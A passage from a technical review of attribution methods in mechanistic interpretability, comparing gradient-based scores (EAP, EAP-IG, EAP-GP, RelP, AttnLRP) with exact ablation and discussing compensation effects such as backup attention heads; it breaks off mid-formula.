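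These results cover only small components in one family of models, and they concern how those components are ranked. Kramár and colleagues didn't compare the sizes of the estimates with the true effects or count false positives, because their procedure measures the top components exactly. Their score for a set of prompts averages the absolute values of the estimates, whereas the true contribution is the absolute value of the average effect, so the two aren't meant to match. A component that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a true contribution of 0, but would score 1 even if every estimate were perfect. Averaging absolute values leads to some unnecessary checks but makes it harder to miss a component whose estimates differ in sign across prompts.

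### Bounding the largest miss

Neither repair guarantees that the screen has found everything, so the researcher still needs the random-subset test to bound the largest effect the screen missed. Suppose subsets that include a certain component change the metric by 0.30 on average, and subsets without it change the metric by 0.25, so the component's estimated effect is 0.05. If the standard error is 0.02, a true effect of 0.10 would be 2.5 standard errors above the estimate. An estimate falls that far below the true value less than 1 per cent of the time, so the researcher can rule out an effect of 0.10 or more with 99 per cent confidence.

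The researcher repeats the calculation for every component the screen left out. The bound on the largest miss is the lowest threshold for which she can rule out a larger effect in all of them, so the least certain component determines it. When Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 highest-scoring components, they found the biggest miss fairly early in one test. In another test, which had no large miss, the bound kept falling as they patched more subsets.

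The test can give inaccurate estimates if components interact. In a simple model where only pairs interact, the average error in a component's estimated effect equals the sum of its interactions multiplied by the probability that a subset includes a given component. If the interactions sum to 2 and each subset includes 1 per cent of the components, the error is 0.02. Smaller subsets reduce this error, but each component then appears in fewer of them, so the researcher has to test more subsets.

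### First-order scores in attribution graphs

Some researchers use first-order scores to map a computation as an attribution graph, in which each connection has a score for one part's influence on another. They usually test only a few of these connections by ablation, so the graphs give less complete evidence than the tests on Pythia.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built such graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image by removing noise in four steps. They replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to give nearly the same output using only a few active features at a time. They also froze the attention weights and normalisation factors. When the set of active features is fixed as well, the input to any feature is a linear function of the earlier features, so a first-order score is the exact effect of removing a source from this simplified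 network.

The real network recomputes its attention and normalisation after a removal, so the exactness doesn't apply to it. The scores leave out a feature's effect on where a head attends, even when that effect is the only reason the feature matters. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

They checked some graphs by changing features during image generation and having annotators label the results without knowing which change had produced them. In the graph for a feature that responds to reflections, one source in the previous layer had a score about ten times as large as any other. Multiplying that source's activation by −30 removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Doing the same to two features with scores about 1 per cent as large left all 85 images unchanged.

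That is good evidence that the scores distinguished one strong source from two very weak ones. It doesn't show whether the scores were the right size, because multiplying an activation by −30 changes it 31 times as much as zeroing it does, and the annotators judged the finished image instead of the target feature.

A second experiment compared choosing features from the graph with choosing those often active at the same time as a given feature, a rule that doesn't use gradients. The model tends to paint some objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as when it asks for a white stop sign. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others chosen by one of the two methods. The requested colour appeared in 82.1 per cent of images with the graph and 76.7 per cent with the simpler rule, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But suppressing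 the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of images compared with 21.7 per cent.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from Goodfire and collaborators, applies first-order scores to pieces of a model's weights. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. The score from one subcomponent to another is the product of the blocked gradient, the source's activation, and a number between 0 and 1 for how necessary the source is on that prompt. The necessity value comes from ablation experiments, so which subcomponents enter the graph doesn't depend on the gradient alone.

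A few ablations in the paper's four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model support the highest scores. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. Removing the subcomponent with the largest score for that answer changed the top prediction to "his". In another prompt, the model had to close an angle bracket, and it gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one of the two subcomponents with the largest scores lowered this to 0.158, and removing the other lowered it to 0.243.

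These checks would expose a score that was wrongly high, but not one that was wrongly low. They also compare different quantities, since the scores measure direct effects and the ablations measure total effects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* itself warns that saturated attention can make such local scores unrepresentative.

### Why trained models can give negative correlations

McCann found that first-order scores correlated negatively with exact ablation in most of his small transformers and had almost no correlation with it in Pythia-70m, which seems incompatible with all of this. The Pythia estimates were also 10 to 100 times too small. McCann's explanation is that once training has converged, the gradient of the loss is small and mostly noise, so nearly all of the effect comes from curvature, which a first-order estimate ignores.

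This explanation needs a further step, because training reduces the gradient with respect to the weights, while attribution uses the gradient with respect to the activations. On a single prompt, the activation gradient can be large even in a fully trained model, but for the average training loss, the two gradients are directly related.

Let component j write x_j = Wh, where h is its internal activity and W is its output matrix. Shrinking W by 1 per cent shrinks the component's inflow by 1 per cent on every token. To first order, the average loss then changes by −0.01 times the average of ∇f(x) · x_j, where f is the loss. If training has reached a minimum, no small change to W affects the average loss to first order, so

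E[∇f(x) · x_j] = 0,

where E is the average over the training data. The average first-order score for zero ablation is therefore zero for every head, MLP layer and neuron, including those whose removal would ruin the model.

The same is true of mean ablation if the component also adds a trainable constant, called a bias, as the layers of Pythia do. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and penalties on large weights shift the minimum slightly, so small scores remain. McCann measured Pythia on only eight sequences of 128 tokens, which adds noise. One would therefore expect tiny scores with almost no relation to the measured effects.

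His small transformers have no biases, so this argument doesn't fully cover their mean ablations. But they had learned to track brackets almost perfectly, and the loss is nearly flat when a model is confident and right. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 5 logits, which gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−5)) = 0.0067. Removing a component that supplies 3 of these logits raises the loss by 0.12, but the first-order estimate is 0.02. Removing one that supplies 8 raises the loss by 3.04, but the estimate is 0.054. The estimates are 6 and 57 times too small, but they rank the two components correctly. If the metric were the logit difference instead of the loss, the estimates would be exactly 3 and 8.

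Kramár and colleagues also used a log-probability, but mostly on one token of one prompt. In that case, the model's confidence reduces all the scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. When the metric is an average over many tokens, the factor differs from token to token, and the order can change.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one component supplies the correct answer's entire 8-logit lead on 99 easy tokens. On one hard token, where the two answers are level, the component favours the wrong answer by 1 logit. Removing it raises the average loss by 0.68, because the model can then only guess on the easy tokens. The first-order estimate is instead a fall of 0.002, because the gradient is so small on the easy tokens that the single hard token outweighs all 99. Enough components of this kind would produce negative correlations like McCann's.

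The size of the components also differed. McCann ablated whole layers in Pythia, and both Nanda's results and Kramár and colleagues' advice suggest caution with components that large. Dhawan, who found much higher correlations in the fly model, ablated far smaller parts and measured the effect on detected motion instead of the training loss.

McCann recommends integrated gradients as the default for any trained model. His results are a good reason not to rely on a gradient at the actual input when the metric is average loss, but they don't show that the same gradient fails for a logit difference on matched prompts. Changing the metric avoids the flat loss, but attention weights can still be saturated, and replacing a whole layer is still a large change.

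## When does averaging gradients along a path help?

McCann recommends using integrated gradients by default but doesn't say which path to use. Integrating along a path for each component takes more compute than exact ablation, so practical methods move the whole network along one path and use the same few gradients for every component. The resulting scores may not match the effects of removing components one at a time, so only tests can show whether they improve on first-order scores.

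### How EAP-IG works

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG as an improvement on edge attribution patching (EAP), the first-order method for edges. It scores every edge as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts. With five steps, the blends are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent clean.
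4. Run the model forward on each blend and then backward from the metric, recording the gradient at every reader's input.
5. Average the five gradients at each reader.
6. For each edge, subtract the corrupted inflow from the clean one and take the dot product of the difference with the reader's average gradient.

The blending happens in the embeddings because there is no word halfway between "John" and "Mary", whereas the average of their two vectors is an input that the model can process. In symbols, if component j writes x_j on the clean prompt and r_j on the corrupted one, the score of its edge to reader v is

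(x_j − r_j) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v f(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), with k running from 1 to m.

Here e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and ∇_v f is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. Suppose the relevant slopes at the five blends are 0.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.4 and 0, and the inflow changes by 2. The average slope is 0.52, so the score is 1.04. EAP would use only the last slope, from the clean prompt, so it would give the edge a score of zero.

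Averaging also makes it possible to use the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction as the metric. With this metric, EAP would give every edge a score of zero, but four of the five blends have nonzero gradients.

To turn scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues start at the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit. They then delete any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge.

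### Embeddings, activations and conductance

EAP-IG moves the embeddings in a straight line, but the activations inside the network follow whatever curve results. Its formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the inflow, without accounting for that curve.

A small example shows why this matters. Two components have outputs u and v, and the metric is their product. As the blend t goes from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), u equals t² and v equals t. Both outputs therefore rise from 0 to 1, and so does the metric. With unlimited steps, the methods give these scores:

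| Method | Score of u | Score of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First-order score at the clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both activations move in a straight line | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Conductance | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Average gradient times total change, as in EAP-IG | ½ | ⅓ | ⅚ |

The gradient with respect to u is v, which averages ½ over the path. Multiplying this average by u's total change of 1 gives ½. But u rises mostly near the clean end, where v is large, so the average gives too much weight to the early part of the path, where u hardly changes.

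Conductance corrects this by multiplying each gradient by the change in the activation over the same step:

Σ (h_k − h_{k−1}) · ∇_h f at step k,

where h_k is the component's activation on the k-th blend. Arora and colleagues call the other form, when researchers apply it to whole components, "technically mathematically incorrect". The chain rule requires each gradient to go with the change that happens at that point. Taking the total change out of the sum is valid only if the activation moves at a constant rate or the gradient stays the same.

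Conductance is complete for any set of components that together carry everything the later network receives, such as all the inflows to the stream at one depth. Adding its scores across several layers can count the same effect more than once. The EAP-IG form is complete only in special cases, such as for the token embeddings, which move in a straight line.

A 2024 method by Marks and colleagues interpolates the activations directly, one block at a time, moving all of a block's outputs together in a straight line. With enough steps, the scores of those outputs add up to the effect of patching the whole block. But every block needs its own set of passes. With five steps, the 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small require 120 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG.

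In the example, the first-order score gives the exact effect of patching u or v alone, but averaging gradients along any of the three shared paths does not. Averaging along a path can therefore make a score less accurate if the metric is linear in each component separately.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits selected by EAP, by EAP-IG with five steps, and by patching every edge exactly. All three methods used the corrupted prompt as the baseline, as did the faithfulness test, which replaced every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. The faithfulness score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts, and 1 if it matches the full model's performance on clean ones.

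| Task | Example of a clean prompt | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The John-and-Mary prompt | Exact patching above 0.8, EAP and EAP-IG about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Exact patching ahead in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG ahead of EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG ahead of EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
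| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP at zero until the circuit has 1,000 edges |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" | EAP about 0.5 at 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL about 1 |

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, but the size of the advantage varied widely. On subject–verb agreement, EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Its circuits also contained many heads with no incoming edges, and deleting those heads left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. Nanda had also found that the first-order estimate was poor for this MLP layer. A single badly underestimated edge can ruin a circuit even when most other scores are accurate.

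Exact patching's scores have no approximation error, but it didn't always produce the best circuit. On category names, EAP-IG with KL reached higher faithfulness than either version of exact patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may do well because it leaves out heads that normally work against the right answer. In that case, it would reproduce the model's performance without capturing its whole mechanism.

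They also compared the scores directly with exact patching, which tests score faithfulness. The Pearson correlation, which depends heavily on the largest scores, was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP. But the Kendall correlation, which measures agreement on the order of all edges, was significantly higher for EAP. EAP-IG's average error wasn't consistently smaller than EAP's either, and its ranking matched exact patching better than EAP's only among roughly the top 50 edges.

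These results make sense because EAP-IG takes its gradients from runs that change the whole prompt rather than just one edge. Dhawan's global path had the same weakness in the fly model. EAP-IG does better on the few edges where the clean gradient is badly misleading, and those edges can determine whether a circuit works.

Earlier evidence for EAP came mostly from its overlap with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can have high overlap and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the components in the handmade John-and-Mary circuit had a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 51 per cent.

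The circuit tests were repeated in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG was better wherever there was a visible difference. Exact patching would have taken too much compute in these models, so the results don't show how closely either method approximated it.

### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for integrated gradients, but Hanna and colleagues found that their circuits improved little beyond three steps. They tested this on three of the tasks and chose five steps to leave a margin. With two steps, the greater-than circuit was unfaithful.

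They suggest two reasons why so few steps were needed. One is that selecting good edges may not require an accurate integral. The other is that a clean and a corrupted prompt probably produce similar activations, whereas a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline are far apart.

An even simpler method was almost as good. It averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts and uses no blends. EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than this average only for subject–verb agreement. By the earlier way of counting compute, the simple average takes 6 units, compared with 4 for EAP and 16 for EAP-IG with five steps.

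Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path works well when the gradient changes steadily between them. It also helps when only one end is in a flat region. For example, if an attention weight is saturated on the clean prompt, the gradient on the corrupted prompt may still be useful. The average fails when both ends are flat and the metric changes only in between. Gradients at intermediate blends of the two ends should help most in that case.

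Hanna and colleagues also compared paths and found that EAP-IG's circuits were about as faithful as those from the slower method that interpolates activations block by block. On five of the six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than those from a variant, implemented in the AutoCircuit software, that interpolates all the components' outputs in the same pass.

### A path that avoids flat regions

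Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that following a straight line wastes steps. For one edge in the John-and-Mary task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. Their method, EAP-GP, uses the model's gradients to choose the path.

The method starts at the clean input and takes five steps of fixed length, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted prompt. It then averages the gradients of the metric at the points visited and multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted inflows. The baseline is again the corrupted prompt.

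The argument for this path has a weakness, because an integral should include flat regions. In the saturation example of Sundararajan and colleagues, half of the path is flat, and averaging over all of it gives the correct effect, 1. Averaging over only the other half and still multiplying by the total change would give 2. EAP-GP also takes steps of a fixed length however far apart the two prompts are, so its update rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted input. Its scores therefore aren't guaranteed to satisfy completeness, though they could still select better edges.

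Zhang and colleagues tested only that selection. They measured circuit faithfulness on the same six tasks, using corrupted values outside the circuit. This table gives the percentages for GPT-2 small when the circuit contains 2.5 per cent of the edges, or about 812.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
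| Category names | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| Capital and country | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Gender bias | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Greater-than | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

(For the greater-than task, another table in the paper gives 97.6 for EAP-IG and 99.8 for EAP-GP, which reverses their order.)

EAP-GP's gain of nearly 18 points on the indirect-object task depends on the size of the circuit. With 1.9 per cent of the edges, EAP-IG and EAP-GP were level at about 65, and with 1 per cent, EAP-IG was slightly ahead. The evidence for EAP-GP is stronger on subject–verb agreement, where it led by more than 10 points at six of the seven sizes. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods were within about 3 points on most tasks, but EAP-GP had a larger lead in small circuits for category names and capitals.

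Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits less faithful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later steps become unstable near the corrupted input. This is another sign that the method isn't approximating a fixed integral, because such an approximation would normally converge as points are added.

EAP-GP also took much longer. It scored the indirect-object task in 232.5 seconds, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. Each new point on the path depends on the one before, and finding it takes an extra forward and backward pass.

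### The Matryoshka benchmark

Arora and colleagues ran a wider comparison with recent models on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 model-task combinations. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

The main metric, CPR, tests circuits rather than individual scores. A method ranks the components, and the evaluator keeps the top 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on, up to all of them, and replaces the values of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. At each size, the evaluator measures the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, where zero corresponds to replacing every component. CPR is the area under the curve of this share plotted against circuit size.

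A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A ranking can still score 0.25 if its circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the components, because the curve must rise to 1 when every component is present. Scores above 1 mean that some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. CPR therefore rewards strong performance even when a circuit doesn't closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

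Arora and colleagues add a second metric, compactness, to give small circuits more weight. It is the share of cases in which a circuit still ranks the right answer higher, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The table gives average results on the benchmark's validation data. All the methods use the contrasting prompt as their baseline.

| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
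|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads and MLP layers** | | | |
| First-order score | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance | 500–5,000 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| **Edges** | | | |
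| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Edge pruning | 5,000 | 2.53 | 0.56 |

For whole heads and MLP layers, increasing the number of steps from five to ten made a large difference, but 30 steps gave no further improvement. The failures with five steps were mostly outside GPT-2 small. On the John-and-Mary task, using ten steps instead of five raised the CPR of Qwen's circuits from 0.25 to 1.37, but raised that of GPT-2 small's circuits only from 1.29 to 1.54. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps based on edges in GPT-2 small, and that choice doesn't carry over to whole components in other models. For edges, ten steps raised the average CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61.

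Conductance scored almost the same on average as the mathematically incorrect form. Arora and colleagues infer that a component's activation changes at a fairly steady rate as the prompts blend. But the scores differed on individual tasks. On the John-and-Mary task in Llama, conductance scored 0.62 and the incorrect form 0.39, while on addition conductance scored 0.26 and the incorrect form 0.48. Both forms also used so few steps that their circuits were often poor, which makes the comparison a weak test of the correction.

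Expected gradients matched the ten-step result with a tenth of the backward passes. Instead of computing gradients at ten fixed points for every prompt, it picks one random point on each prompt's path:

E[(h(clean) − h(corrupted)) · ∇_h f at a random blend],

where E is the average over prompts and blends. Each single score is noisy, but the noise largely averages out over hundreds of prompts. The method is therefore a good choice for average scores over a dataset. To explain one prompt, a researcher would still have to sample many points.

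One random point per prompt does better than five fixed ones. A likely reason is that random points cover the whole path, while the five fixed points start at 20 per cent clean and never sample the stretch closest to the corrupted prompt.

Edge pruning learns a mask instead of scoring edges with a fixed formula. The mask gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original inflow the edge keeps. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to preserve performance on the task, while a penalty pushes most of them towards zero. Because the numbers are trained together, the mask can reflect redundancy and interactions between edges that separate scores miss.

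The mask had a higher CPR than expected gradients (2.53 compared with 1.59), but its compactness was far lower. Arora and colleagues trained the mask for a single target, removing 99 per cent of edges, and the benchmark used the mask's values to rank edges for circuits of every size. Their own method, Matryoshka Attribution, also learns a mask but varies the target size during training. It scored 2.06 for heads and MLP layers and 6.59 for edges.

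A score of 6.59 means the circuits produce, on average, several times the full model's logit difference. These circuits isolate the components that favour the right answer, but they don't behave like the full model. Exact patching replaces one head or MLP layer at a time, so its scores have no approximation error, yet the resulting circuits have an average CPR of only about 1.15, lower than those from ten-step integrated gradients. A higher CPR therefore isn't evidence that a method estimates single removals more accurately.

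### Changing the backward pass instead

Relevance patching (RelP), a method from 2025, is meant to correct the gradient without computing it at several points. It runs the model once forward and once backward on the clean prompt, but modifies the backward pass to treat attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants.

For example, the GELU function, which many transformers use in their MLP layers, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.977 and the output is 1.954. The ordinary slope there is 1.085, because raising the input also raises the factor. RelP holds the factor fixed and uses 0.977 as the slope.

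If the baseline is zero, RelP estimates the change as 0.977 × 2 = 1.954, which is exact, while the ordinary gradient gives 2.17. RelP's fixed factor equals the average slope of GELU between 0 and 2, so it gives the same result as integrating the gradient along that path, without computing any intermediate points. If the input falls only from 2 to 1, the true change is 1.113, and the ordinary gradient's estimate of 1.085 is closer than RelP's 0.977. RelP assumes a baseline of zero, although researchers often multiply its result by a difference from another prompt.

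When a network multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the gradient through each. This corrects the double counting that Edin and colleagues describe for a component that feeds both a query and a key. But if only one quantity changes, the estimate is half the true effect.

On the MIB tasks, with the contrasting prompt as baseline, RelP's circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average CPR of 0.72, better than the 0.46 of ordinary first-order scores but well below the 1.30 of ten-step integrated gradients. RelP probably falls short partly because it leaves out a component's effect on where later heads attend. Letting ordinary gradients flow through the attention weights raised the average to 0.85.

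A related method, AttnLRP, keeps that route and halves the gradients through the products inside attention. It uses one backward pass per prompt and scored 1.32, about the same as ten-step integrated gradients. GIM, which softens the softmax during the backward pass so that its gradient is less likely to vanish, scored 1.31.

For circuits made of individual neurons, Arora and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 in which RelP found neurons with real causal effects. Their own comparison with integrated gradients uses AttnLRP instead. It covers eight tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, four on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic, again with contrasting prompts as the baseline. Averaging the CPR over the eight tasks gives these results:

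| Components ranked | First-order score | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.66 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| MLP neurons | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.63 |
| MLP neurons and heads | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.65 |

AttnLRP beat integrated gradients on all eight tasks when the components included neurons, but did worse on all eight when the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers. These tests measured circuit faithfulness, so they don't show which method better predicts the effect of removing a single neuron.

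For neurons, averaging along a path was no better than using the gradient at the clean prompt. Both methods used 5,000 backward passes, but integrated gradients took ten steps on each of 500 prompts, while the first-order method used one pass on each of 5,000 prompts. The difference in data probably doesn't explain the result, because expected gradients also used 5,000 prompts and averaged 1.47.

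For whole heads and MLP layers, averaging gradients along a path helped almost only on the arithmetic tasks. On the four agreement tasks, the CPR of first-order scores was within 0.04 of that of integrated gradients. On each of the four arithmetic tasks, first-order scores had a CPR of 0.14, slightly worse than a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. The MLP layers are probably the cause. On the main benchmark, Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with their learned ranking about MLP layers but not about attention heads, which is consistent with first-order estimates being less reliable for large changes.

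## Is removing one component at a time the right standard?

Exact ablation can correctly measure the effect of removing each component and still rank the components badly. In the benchmark that Arora and colleagues used, circuits built from exact patching scored lower than those built from ten-step integrated gradients. The score A_j describes an experiment that removes component j and leaves every other component in place. How useful that experiment is depends on what the other components do when j is gone.

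### How later layers make up for a loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured how each attention and MLP layer affects the logit of the model's top answer at the last token. They defined a layer's direct effect as what its own output adds to that logit, with the final normalisation factor held at its normal value. They measured its total effect as the change in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and reran the rest of the network.

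For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes away whatever later layers would have built on it.

Changes in the later layers explain the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that had raised it was ablated.

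The total effect is therefore the direct effect minus the compensation. If a layer adds 2 logits and later layers contribute 1.4 more once it is gone, the logit falls by only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues found roughly these proportions in the middle layers, where the two kinds of change together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation also tracked the direct effect closely. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the two explained 92 per cent of the variance. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the output through later layers.

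Ablation gives a component's net contribution to the intact network under one kind of compensation but not the other. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 logits and a later MLP layer always cancels 70 per cent of whatever it receives in that direction. The attention layer's net contribution is 0.6, and ablation correctly gives 0.6. Suppose instead that the later layer is a backup that adds nothing until the attention layer is missing, and then adds 1.4. Ablation again gives 0.6, although the intact network gets the full 2 logits from the attention layer. Measuring the later layers' direct effects before and after the ablation can distinguish the two cases.

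Both cases occurred in the 7-billion-parameter model. After ablating an early layer, much of the compensation came from attention layers, but after ablating layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that cancelled less than usual. Some of what researchers call self-repair is therefore ordinary cancellation, which a small total effect describes accurately.

Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from training with dropout. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The study covered only one model, one kind of prompt and whole layers, and it did not identify which heads compensate.

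### Looking for backups by removing other heads first

Wang and colleagues identified some of the backup heads for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. In their circuit, three heads called name movers write the correct name to the output, and eight others can take over from them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group directly adds to the logit difference before and after setting the three name movers' outputs to zero.

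| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers directly supply almost as much as the whole difference, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The known backups make up 1.11 of the loss. The other 133 heads make up slightly more, 1.17, mostly because they stop working against the right answer. The eight backups are therefore only part of the explanation. (The two runs also have different normalisation factors, so some of the gains may be rescaling.)

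The effects of removing heads one at a time don't reveal any of this:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing all together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of removing single components add up to nearly the effect of removing the whole group. A researcher who checked the name movers would find their effects additive and have no reason to suspect a backup. Only removing both groups together shows that the single effects add up to about half the real effect.

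Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove that some backups are invisible to any score based on single ablations and gradients in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the main heads are present and 0 when they are missing, let b be the output of a backup, and let the metric be

q + (1 − q)b.

With q = 1 and b = 1, removing the backup does not change the metric, and the slope with respect to b is zero. Both are also true of a component that the network never uses. If q is 0, however, removing the backup lowers the metric from 1 to 0, while removing the unused component still has no effect.

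A global path from zero would distinguish the backup from the unused component. As q and b rise together from 0 to 1, the average slope with respect to b is ½, so the backup scores ½ and the unused component scores zero. The min(s, 1) example with two equal inflows worked the same way. Gong and colleagues didn't test such a path, because their version of EAP-IG changes the heads of one layer at a time and recomputes all the other layers.

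Their own method, CoAx, compares two ablations of each candidate head u:

score of u = (effect of removing u after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model).

Here the effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token, so it has a size but no sign. The researcher has to supply the set of main heads but not the right answer.

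Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. The table gives the AUROC for finding the known backups, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Type of score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
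| EAP-IG, one layer at a time | 0.581 | not tested | not tested |

Removing a backup from an intact model has little effect, so even a perfect estimate of that effect would rank backups low. The figures for the intact model are therefore not evidence that those scores are inaccurate. The large improvement comes from comparing the two states, and using exact rather than first-order scores then makes little difference. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, computing the difference between two sets of attribution-patching scores takes the equivalent of 6 forward passes per prompt, while CoAx takes 284.

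Using means instead of zeros as the replacement value raised the AUROC to 0.753 for single ablation and 0.974 for CoAx. The choice of main heads matters more. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them changed the output and the logit difference. When CoAx used these groups in place of the name movers, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result doesn't come from just any damage to the model.

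The evidence has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by removing the name movers, which favours any method that does the same. Only four of CoAx's top eight heads were known backups. And although importance scores missed the backups, simple measurements of the intact model found them well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name gave 0.96.

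To test whether the selected heads compensate for the name movers, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight other heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Holding CoAx's top eight fixed lowered performance by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. Holding GradDrop's top eight fixed lowered it even more, by 1.36 logits, although none of those heads was a known backup.

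CoAx's advantage over gradient methods also disappeared in other models. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help to continue a repeated sequence. They then removed ten more heads chosen by each method and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads instead. The average ratio was 6.70 for CoAx, 6.59 for attribution patching, 6.86 for GradDrop and 4.20 for single ablation, and single ablation beat CoAx in three of the eight models. Nobody has labelled the backups in these models, so a method can score well by choosing any heads whose removal is harmful, whether or not they are backups.

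### Why single effects do not add up

The effects of removing components one at a time may not sum to the effect of removing them together, even when every component is active. An MLP layer's input includes the output of the attention heads in the same layer, so removing a head also changes the MLP layer's output. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives an exact formula for this change, taken from a companion paper.

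Let r be the vector that the MLP layer receives, η the part of it that the head wrote, and g(r) the MLP layer's output. Removing the head changes that output by

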